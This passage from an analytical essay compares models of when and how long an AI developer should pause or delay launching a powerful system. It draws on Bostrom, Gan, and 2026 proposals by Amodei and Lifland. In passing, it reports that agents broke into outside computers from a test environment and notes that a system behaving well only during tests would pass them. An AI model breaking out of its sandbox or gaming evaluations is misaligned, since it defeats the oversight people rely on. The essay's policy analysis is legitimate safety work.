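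Preparation can also make people too confident in a saved lead. If preparation raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.75, the developer could reasonably wait until the probability of danger reached 46 percent instead of 37. But *q* has to include the chance that somebody will slow down later. A government with excellent tests and no willingness to act on them has a *q* close to zero, so its threshold should be close to 8 percent.

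Neither proposal rules this out. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may one day "cease" to be sufficient, but they do not say what evidence would show that it had. Their argument about long delays applies here too, because waiting until the danger is unmistakable may make a slowdown as late as it would make a law. The Institute for Progress does ask for thresholds, but crossing one would only lead the government to consider moving resources, and the institute does not ask anyone to commit to the plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

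A firm commitment made too early could use up the lead on a false alarm, so their caution is understandable. But a commitment can be conditional. A company or a government could publish which test results would make it slow down, when it expects the tests to be finished, and what it will do if they aren't finished by then. Without a plan for unfinished tests, a developer could put off the decision indefinitely by not finishing them.

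## How long to hold back a system that is ready: Bostrom's timing models

A developer that has finished a very capable system can hold it back to give safety researchers time to make it less dangerous. During the delay, though, people go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might have cured, and civilisation stays exposed to other threats. Even a developer without rivals can therefore wait too long or release too early.

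### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple model of this choice, in which humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it likes. If the launch succeeds, the danger of extinction is over, and if it fails, everybody dies. Before the launch, humanity faces a background hazard *h*, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The aim is to maximise the chance of ending up with a successful launch.

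Let *A* be the chance that a launch today would succeed. Each year of waiting reduces humanity's prospects by a fraction *h*, because humanity may not survive the year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research raises *A* by a fraction larger than *h*, and humanity should launch when that yearly gain falls to *h*.

Suppose research cuts the risk of a failed launch by the same proportion *g* every year, and write *r* for −ln(1 − *g*). The best moment to launch is then when the risk has fallen to

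*h* / (*h* + *r*).

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the figure Carlsmith assumes, and safety progress of 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once the risk of doing so has fallen to about 0.9 percent. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach this threshold, which is about 38 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. A higher background hazard is a reason to launch sooner. If it were 1 percent a year, the threshold would be almost 9 percent.

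### Launch now or never

Bostrom asks a similar question but counts only the interests of people alive today. If they don't die in an AI catastrophe, they will most likely die of something else. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who has severe heart disease and will die without the operation.

His first calculation allows only two choices, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for about 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everybody with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

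(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 more years of life. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. The calculation also compares only launching now with never launching, although launching later is possible. A patient who would accept a 97 percent risk of dying in surgery should still wait a month if the surgeon is improving quickly.

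### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

In the next model the developer can choose the date. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch from its starting value *p*₀. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This is almost the same as Binder's threshold, with the ordinary death rate in place of the chance of extinction. Because the death rate is 25 times as high as Carlsmith's extinction hazard, the developer should accept far more risk. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, it launches at a risk of 19 percent instead of 0.9.

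| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very slow, a year of waiting hardly lowers the risk, but one person in 40 still dies, so it is better to launch at once. When research is very fast, waiting is well worth it, but the work is soon done. The longest waits come in between. For a starting risk of 80 percent, the formula gives a maximum of about 20 years, at a progress rate of around 2.5 percent a year. (One entry in the paper's table seems to be a misprint. For 1 percent progress and a starting risk of 95 percent it gives 14.3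 years, whereas the formula gives 31.)

Bostrom then adds refinements that partly cancel out. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the basic wait is 9.4 years. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, centuries of extra life lose most of their value and the wait grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years. If people also value an extra year less the more years they already expect, it grows again to 8.4 years, and the developer would still launch at a risk of about 21 percent.

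The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, if safety improves by 10 percent a year, someone with a constant 1 percent chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a risk of 8 percent, and someone with a 10 percent chance should accept 48 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier still. He also warns that the launch could be postponed endlessly if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

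### A burst of progress once the system exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate. In Bostrom's more detailed model, researchers make only moderate progress before the system exists, because they have to work on its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, progress is very fast for a few months and fairly fast for another year. By then they have solved the easier problems, so progress drops back to about its original rate for five years and then becomes very slow.

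Bostrom works through eight scenarios, which differ in how long the system takes to arrive and how fast safety improves in the ordinary phases. The table shows one in which the system arrives after five years and the risk starts at 50 percent.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| First months with the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
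| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| Very slow progress | unlimited | 2% | falls slowly |

In this case the developer should hold the system back for 1.3 years, until the end of the second fast phase, and then launch at a risk of 20 percent. The best pause would be 3.6 months if the risk had started at 5 percent and five years if it had started at 95 percent. Across all eight scenarios, the best pause is never longer than 6.3 years. When the system takes 20 years to arrive and safety improves by 10 percent a year in the meantime, the pause is never longer than 3.6 months, because nearly nine tenths of the original risk is gone before the system exists.

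The same few pause lengths recur because safety progress slows suddenly at the end of each phase. The slowdown raises the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting, so many developers who were right to wait the day before should launch that day. In the paper's table, some pause is worthwhile in 44 cases, and in 32 of them it ends exactly when a phase does. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years therefore mostly reflect how long Bostrom assumed that fast progress would last.

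Bostrom also lets the developer shorten the years before the system exists. In the scenario above, the developer should skip those years entirely if it can, hold the finished system for 1.3 years, and launch five years earlier than it otherwise would have. This raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 percent, but the earlier launch is still better in this model because about one person in eight would have died in those five years.

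Hurrying can make sense even when the danger is extreme. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to arrive, safety improves by 5 percent a year in the ordinary phases, and the risk starts at 95 percent. A developer that can't hurry should launch after 11.3 years. A developer that can hurry should finish the system early, hold it for longer, and launch after ten years. The risk at launch is similar, about 32 percent with hurrying and 30 percent without, because the developer gets the burst of safety progress either way.

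Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks people have more control over how long they hold back a system that is ready than over when it arrives, which depends on technical difficulty and competition.

### Keeping the lead for the end

In the model, a developer with a limited lead reduces the risk more by using it just after the system is finished than before the system exists. An extra year of research beforehand cuts the risk by 5 or 10 percent of its value, depending on the scenario, while the same year just after completion cuts it by 43 percent. A 40 percent risk would fall to 38 or 36 percent in the first case and to 23 percent in the second.

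Even a short lead is valuable at that point. The first 3.6 months cut the risk by 30 percent, and the full burst of 1.3 years cuts it by 48 percent. A company that is only four months ahead could get more than half of the benefit, as long as it still had those four months when the system was ready.

In the model, all the danger from AI is step hazard, which comes at launch, so a system held in a laboratory adds none. However, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers from a test environment. If a system being held back had a 1 percent chance each month of causing a catastrophe, Binder's rule would shorten the best pause in the 50 percent case from 1.3 years to 3.6 months. The risk at launch would fall quickly enough in the first months to justify waiting, but too slowly over the following year.

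### Testing while waiting

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the developer doesn't know exactly how risky its system is. The starting risk may be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test. A system whose risk is 30 percent at that point has a 30 percent chance of failing the test.

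In the scenario where the system already exists, the developer first estimates the risk at 50 percent, the average of the seven values. The first test comes after about two months, when safety work has lowered the average to 40 percent. Passing the test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and failing raises it to 64 percent. The developer then compares launching now with continuing, given what it might still learn.

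The best plan therefore becomes a policy for what to do after each possible series of results, instead of a fixed date. In this scenario, a system that starts at 1 percent is held back for 1.4 years on average, one that starts at 50 percent for 4.9 years, and one that starts at 99 percent for 8.9 years. A developer that knew its system was in the 1 percent group would launch immediately, but without better tests it can't avoid this unnecessary delay, which averages 1.4 years.

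Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the developer's average wait in four of the eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In one scenario, the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are still better off on average, because the developer launches much sooner when a system keeps passing its tests.

The gains are small, at most 3.6 percent on the scale that measures how well people fare. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests he assumed, which are rare and crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not reliably a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. If the system already exists and later progress is 5 percent a year, his schedule puts tests at about two, seven and 20 months after the start, with the next more than four years after that.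 A developer with a year's lead would get only two results, and passing both tests would still leave an estimated risk of about 13 percent. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass them all.

### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects mainly that the paper considers only people alive today. By contrast, Bostrom's earlier work did much to popularise the view that the far future matters enormously. Haggstrom calls the passage that sets future generations aside a "deniability clause", which he thinks lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them.

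The choice greatly affects how long the best pause is. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule, which aims at the survival of humanity, gives a best pause of about 66 years in the scenario in the table above, instead of 1.3. Someone who cares about future generations can wait through the years of very slow progress, because the deaths of existing people don't end humanity's prospects.

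Under either view, though, a developer with a one-year lead should hold the system back for the whole year once it is ready, because the ideal pause is longer than the lead allows. The views differ on whether to seek an international agreement that could extend the pause to decades.

In reply to a reader with similar concerns, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that his paper takes the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks the paper's view may be one part of a more plausible one and worth working out separately. That approach is reasonable, but the abstract presents the comparison with surgery as the right one without qualification, and a reader could easily miss that the comparison depends on leaving out future generations.

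Haggstrom also doubts that the paper captures what existing people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper never raises. Bostrom replied to the reader that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to analyse the odds. This is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on it.

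Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. This raises another problem, because a 97 percent chance of killing everybody is then equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would call the second option mass murder, though it is arguably better than the first, since the survivors could have descendants.

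Bostrom has replied that 97 percent is the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, not a risk he calls acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected deaths are the same. Both points are fair, but the second gives reason to doubt that expected years of life can settle the question.

The models also depend on how quickly people would die without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if other medical advances cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year by the time the system was ready, the best pause in the 50 percent case would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but he thinks large reductions are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He is probably right over a wait of one or two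 years. The missing estimate matters more for the waits of ten years or longer in his basic model, during which medicine could improve a lot.

### No rival, and an assumed burst

The developer in these models has no competitors, so it can hold back its system for 6.3 years if that is best. Real leads are much shorter, and Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a small number of months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. He does not derive a policy from his calculations, partly for such reasons and because a pause can backfire in many ways.

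The model assumes that a successful launch makes everyone safe, but a rival, besides changing the length of the pause, might launch a dangerous system of its own the following month. Hurrying also looks less attractive if the rival copies the leader, because the rival's system would be ready sooner too. A leader should hurry only if its lead when the system is ready would be at least as large as without hurrying.

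The advice to keep the lead for the end depends on the burst of safety progress. Some burst is plausible, but Bostrom chose the rates of 70 and 25 percent himself. Across his eight scenarios he varies the wait for the system, the speed of ordinary progress, the death rate and people's attitude to risk, but he never varies the burst rates, the assumption that matters most for a developer with a lead.

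If the burst is removed from the basic timing model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and steady progress of 5 percent a year, the best launch date is 8.8 years away whether the system is ready now or in five years. The developer therefore gains nothing by getting the system ready sooner, and a month of its lead cuts the risk by the same proportion whenever it is used.

Amodei finds today's agents far more informative than the models of 2023, which is some evidence that safety research gets easier as systems improve. But this suggests gradual improvement at least as much as a sudden jump at the end. If today's agents already resemble the dangerous system closely enough, part of the burst of safety progress is happening now, and a developer that saves its whole lead for a finished superintelligence will miss that part. In Gan's model, which has no burst, an earlier pause is better.

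## At which stage of development a pause of fixed length saves most

A developer that can pause only once must decide how far AI should advance before the pause begins. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the most detailed answer, where Gan calculates how much danger a pause removes depending on which month of the takeoff period it starts in.

### The scenario

Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months for takeoff at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (a cumulative hazard of 1.386) and a 12-month lead. These figures are judgments that the AI Futures Project calls highly uncertain and gives "for the sake of example". Other estimates are lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

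The productivity of safety research also comes from a judgment. The AI Futures Project guesses that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this arrangement as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. A month of research at the usual level, 5 percent of computing power, must remove 8.3 percent of the hazard at every later level of capability. The scenario is not evidence that pausing works, because Gan chose this rate to produce that effect. It is more useful for comparing starting dates.

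Gan places about three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which AI crosses in just the last three months. Progress speeds up 28-fold over the period because computing power grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast, and AI's own help multiplies that speed by ten. The hazard therefore rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. If it stayed at that final level for a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 70 percent.

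### What a month of pause is worth

Imagine that the developer stops advancing for a short time, continues its safety research, and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The pause has one benefit and one cost. The benefit is that the new safety knowledge reduces all the hazard still to come. If *A* is the hazard still ahead and research removes a fraction *m* of it each month, a month of pause saves about *mA*. The cost is that the existing system stays in operation for another month, which adds its state hazard *w*. The net saving per month is

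*v* = *mA* − *w*.

At the start of the takeoff period, all the hazard is still ahead, so *A* is 1.386. The learning rate *m* is 0.086, and the existing system is fairly harmless, with a *w* of about 0.002. A month of pause therefore saves

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

A year-long pause reduces the hazard by less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. Twelve months of research remove as much hazard as (1 − e^(−12*m*))/*m*, or about 7.5, months at the initial rate. This lowers the cumulative hazard by 7.5 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. The chance of catastrophe is then 40 percent, the figure that Gan started from.

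A developer can save more by switching its computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause. It then learns 2.16 times as fast, and a month at the start saves 0.255 instead of 0.117. A year of pausing this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

The table is based on Gan's formulas. The value of a month and the break-even figure are calculated at the normal rate of safety research, and the last column is calculated for a 12-month pause with the faster rate.

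| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (*A*) | Hazard of standing still (*w*) | Value of a month (*v*) | Monthly cut in later hazard needed to break even | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 1.4% | 31% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 4.8% | 50% |
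| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 24% | 81% |

A later pause is worth less because there is less danger left to prevent and the system that keeps running during the pause is more dangerous. At the normal rate of safety research, a month's pause stops reducing the risk of catastrophe at month 15.9 and increases it after that. At the faster rate, this change happens at month 16.7. If the developer uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, it learns at half the normal rate, and the change happens at month 14.8.

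The break-even column shows why doubts about the productivity of safety research are a reason to pause early. A pause at the start lowers the risk even if research is about a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes, but a pause at month 15 lowers it only if research is more than half as productive as he assumes.

Pausing at the start would still be best if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75 percent. If safety research removed the same share of that chance, the pause at the start would cut it to about 3 percent, and starting later would leave it higher. The ranking of dates also doesn't depend on the danger being concentrated in the last three months. Gan shows that the earliest pause is best whenever safety research stays equally productive, its results keep their value, and systems do not become safer to operate as they become more capable.

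"Earliest" here means the start of the takeoff period, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect between 2027 and 2030, by their median estimates. Under the formula, there is almost no reason to pause before then. Even if existing systems posed no danger, a month's pause could save at most 0.119, compared with 0.117 at the start of takeoff.

The formula also implies that a developer should use its whole lead or none of it. If the first month of a pause is worthwhile, so is every later month, because the danger from the paused system and the danger ahead fall in the same proportion. Gan proves that a pause of intermediate length is never the single best choice if the only aim is to reduce the total hazard. This result doesn't account for the value of keeping some lead in case the alarm was false.

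### When waiting is better

The arguments for saving a lead until dangerous systems are close would support starting a pause later. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof wants a slowdown to gain as much useful time as possible in "critical windows" near the dangerous capability. Bostrom's argument about a burst of safety progress uses a similar idea.

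Gan tests this by changing two assumptions. In one test, safety research becomes steadily more productive as AI advances, reaching three times its starting productivity by the end of the capability scale. In the other, safety knowledge fades as AI changes, so that half of what researchers learn at the start still applies at the end. Gan uses a 12-month pause and the faster rate of safety research throughout.

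| Safety research at the end of the scale | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

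Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both assumptions change. The reason lies in how much a year of pause reduces the hazard at the very end of the scale, where the danger is greatest.

If knowledge lasts, a pause at the start removes 89 percent of that final hazard. If safety research has become more productive by month 9.2, a pause then would remove 93 percent, a small gain because little hazard was left to remove. But waiting would leave the developer without the extra protection for the first nine months, which account for about 6 percent of the total danger in the main scenario. The developer would also spend the pause running a system about four times as dangerous to operate.

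If knowledge fades but research does not get more productive, a pause at the start removes only 67 percent of the final hazard, which leaves more to gain by waiting. Waiting until month 9.2 raises the share removed only to 72 percent, however, because AI has covered less than a fifth of the capability scale by then and most of the fading is still to come. If research also gets more productive, waiting raises the share from 67 to 79 percent, which is enough to make up for the danger during the wait.

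Even so, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. If a developer waits until month 9.2 but research does not become more productive and knowledge does not fade, the chance is 24 percent instead of 15, an increase about three times as large as the possible reduction. If these were the only two possibilities, a developer would have to be roughly 75 percent sure that research becomes more productive and knowledge fades before waiting made sense.

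The case for waiting is stronger if AI advances more slowly. In a version where the takeoff period lasts 36 months, the best time to start the pause with both changes is month 26.1. The risk is then 25 percent, compared with 31 percent for pausing immediately. AI has covered only about a quarter of the capability scale by then, so a pause can come late in the takeoff period while AI is still far from its most dangerous stage.

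These tests cover fairly mild changes. If safety research became ten times as productive near the end, as some supporters of a late pause may expect, the best date could be much later than month 9.2. Gan does not estimate how productive safety research will become, and nobody else has measured this.

### When the monthly hazard has a limit

A government might also limit the risk in any single month. The pause must then be timed so that the monthly risk stays below the limit before the pause, during it, and after development resumes. This can rule out the start date that would reduce total risk the most.

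Gan applies such limits on the hazard to the version in which research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades. With a limit of 0.15 a month, which allows about a 14 percent chance of catastrophe each month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard within the limit. If the pause starts earlier, research is less productive and more of its results fade, so the hazard exceeds the limit near the end of the period. If it starts later, the hazard exceeds the limit before the pause begins.

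The best permitted date to start the pause is month 13.5, which leaves a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. Without the limit, the developer could start in month 9.2 and reduce the chance to 27 percent. The limit makes the outcome worse because it restricts the risk in the most dangerous month, while the chance of catastrophe depends on the risk across all months. A looser limit of 0.30 permits any start between months 8.5 and 16.7, including month 9.2.

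A limit of 0.049 a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies, is close to the 1 percent per company that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. No 12-month pause would meet this limit. A pause at the start would have to be longer than the lead, lasting 35.5 months, or 17.2 months in the main scenario where knowledge lasts and research stays equally productive.

The developer can still meet this strict limit if it keeps doing extra safety work after the pause. In a policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay", it spends the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the developer needs only an eighth of it for capability research, instead of half, and uses the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent. So what the developer does after the pause can matter more than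 when the pause begins.

The drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service, but a real company would also have to survive that long without revenue. A milder version starts with 7.5 months of safety research, then splits computing power between capability research, safety and customers. It loses 4.1 percent of the value and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

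Both versions depend on how productive safety research is. If it is less than 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even the strict version breaks the limit. Below 57 percent, no policy can keep both the hazard under the limit and the delay under 12 months.

### Pausing while computing power grows

In the comparison of starting dates, the developer resumes at its old pace, although it has four times as much computing power after the year-long pause. A developer with rivals may prefer to use all of that power to catch up. If it did so after a 12-month pause at the start, it would finish the takeoff period only 5.2 months late.

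To isolate the effect of catching up, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A pause would then only add state hazard if computing power did not grow. If it does grow, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits with a fairly harmless system. Afterwards, AI passes through the more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, which saves 0.201 of state hazard.

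A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the developer takes it while its system is still fairly safe. A pause that starts in month 12.8 has no net effect on that chance, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

The result also relies on step hazard being the same however fast AI advances. This may be false if a developer rushes through several levels after a pause and makes mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

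### Does a faster advance carry more danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, provide a way to express this worry precisely. They add up danger over levels of technology instead of over months. For state hazard, the danger at each level is the monthly hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster reduces it. For the danger that comes from advancing, they suppose that the monthly hazard is proportional to speed raised to a power *ζ*. A faster advance also takes fewer months, so the danger of covering a given distance is proportional to

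speed^(*ζ* − 1).

If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference to the risk, just as the risk in Russian roulette depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger and not on how quickly. If *ζ* is 2, covering the same distance twice as fast is twice as dangerous. This could happen if the same few people had to check two new systems at once. If *ζ* is below 1, a faster advance is safer.

Gan assumes that *ζ* is 1, but nobody has measured it for AI. If *ζ* is higher and the step hazard at the original speed stays the same, the benefit of pausing and catching up disappears at about *ζ* = 1.65. At *ζ* = 2, the pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 78 percent, instead of lowering it to 70 percent as it does at *ζ* = 1.

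If a developer resumes at its old pace, it covers every level as fast as it would have without a pause, so it doesn't need to know *ζ*. The 15 percent figure for pausing at once therefore holds for any *ζ*, though it depends on the developer keeping much of its new computing power out of capability research.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use their method to argue against slowing technology in general. If a fixed level of technology carries even a small hazard every year, a world that stays at that level forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe. It can survive only by reaching technologies that make it safer. When the danger comes only from the level of technology, advancing faster never lowers the chance of survival. They add that people in a richer world are willing to give up more for safety. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is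 typically positive and may easily be high.

This appears to contradict Gan, who finds that a one-year pause removes most of the danger. The models differ in what makes the world safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, safety depends only on the level of technology, so researchers learn nothing during a pause. In Gan's model, researchers make progress on safety every month, even while AI stands still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of technology. In that example, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

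They also consider technology as a whole over the very long run. Their argument is a good reason not to halt AI permanently, but it applies much less to a one-year pause by a developer that intends to continue. They find the effect of speed ambiguous when the danger comes from developing new technologies, which is the kind of danger many people fear most from AI.

### What would decide between early and late

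The case for an early pause depends most on how well safety knowledge carries over to later systems. Developers could partly measure this by testing whether methods devised on one model still work on its successors. They could also check whether the same amount of safety research finds and fixes more problems on newer models. If old methods keep failing and research on newer models is much more productive, a later pause becomes more attractive. These tests would not measure how much each method reduces the chance of catastrophe, which is what *m* stands for.

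It is also unknown whether the danger ends with the takeoff period. In the main scenario it does, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help keep its successors under control. If the danger continues, *A* does not shrink to zero at the end of the period, and safety knowledge gained late can still reduce a lot of hazard. Gan finds that late delays are more useful in that case.

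The model limits the delay to 12 months, whenever the pause takes place, and includes no rival that reacts. Gan adds a rival in *Agreements Have a Clock*, but that rival follows a fixed course. The best date for a pause could change if a rival responded by pausing too, or by speeding up to take the lead. A leader has a reason to pause early if it expects its example to persuade the rival, and to improve its security first if it expects the rival to race.

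The model also assumes that the developer follows its plan, so it overstates the benefit of waiting if there is a real chance that the later pause never happens. In the version where waiting is best, waiting lowers the risk from 30 to 27 percent, while not pausing leaves it at 75 percent. A 7 percent chance that the pause never happens is therefore enough to cancel the benefit.

A developer would also have to know where it is in the takeoff period. felipecalerof points out that people may not know when they are in a critical window. If takeoff lasts only nine months, the shortest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, a developer that waits until month 9.2 to pause will miss the takeoff period.

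## Slow now, later or in steps: the proposals of 2026

The timing models mostly compare single pauses, in which a developer uses its whole lead at once. Many 2026 proposals from developers and researchers would instead slow AI a little at a time, or slow it more as it becomes more capable.

### A pause first, then negotiations

The AI Futures Project proposes the largest and earliest slowdown. Lifland writes that the US should pause AI research and development to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Blueprints for that slowdown include the group's own Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Plan S, which would ban the development of powerful AI until researchers know how to build it safely. Lifland would have the US resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined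 to race to superintelligence. The US would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down too.

In the timing models, a pause gives time for safety research, whereas in this plan it mainly gives time to seek an agreement, after which the size of the lead would matter much less. That makes sense if, as Lifland believes, a year of lead is far too short. But the plan goes badly wrong if the talks drag on and collapse, because a six-month halt would leave the US with about half of its one-year lead for the most dangerous period.

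### Slower progress without a stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the US would seek an understanding with China. Amodei stressed that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to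 confirm it, not halting model training.

The November essay turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limit is the most concrete. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human understanding what it did. AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to. To draw a line between them, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period substantially.

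Amodei and Lifland disagree about pausing largely because they disagree about how hard safety is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to take the optimistic view because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to raise its standards. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond Amodei's own view, though Lifland's pessimism is also a judgment.

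### The case against slowing now

The LessWrong writer wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now could well mean it is never developed, because the pause would probably cause a loss of investment. Wolajacy cites the recent leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia as a sign of how easily investors panic.

Grace thinks a very long stop is unlikely, and compares such fears to those of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The worry about investment is also weaker for the milder proposals, because a rule that moves chips from research to paying customers leaves a company with revenue and may even raise it. But the rule would still disappoint investors who paid for the promise of much stronger models, so some risk to investment remains.

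Leicht's objection to pausing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), bears more directly on the lead. He thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt and later resume from a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, going faster when security and society are keeping up and slower when they are not, but he complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

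### How each rule spreads the slowing over time

In August, the AI Futures Project described four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another fixes how companies divide that power, for example at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so if one passed off capability research as safety research, its competitors could use the discoveries. A third option is a waiting period, such as nine months, before companies may use a new model for AI research. The most ambitious is a cap on risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

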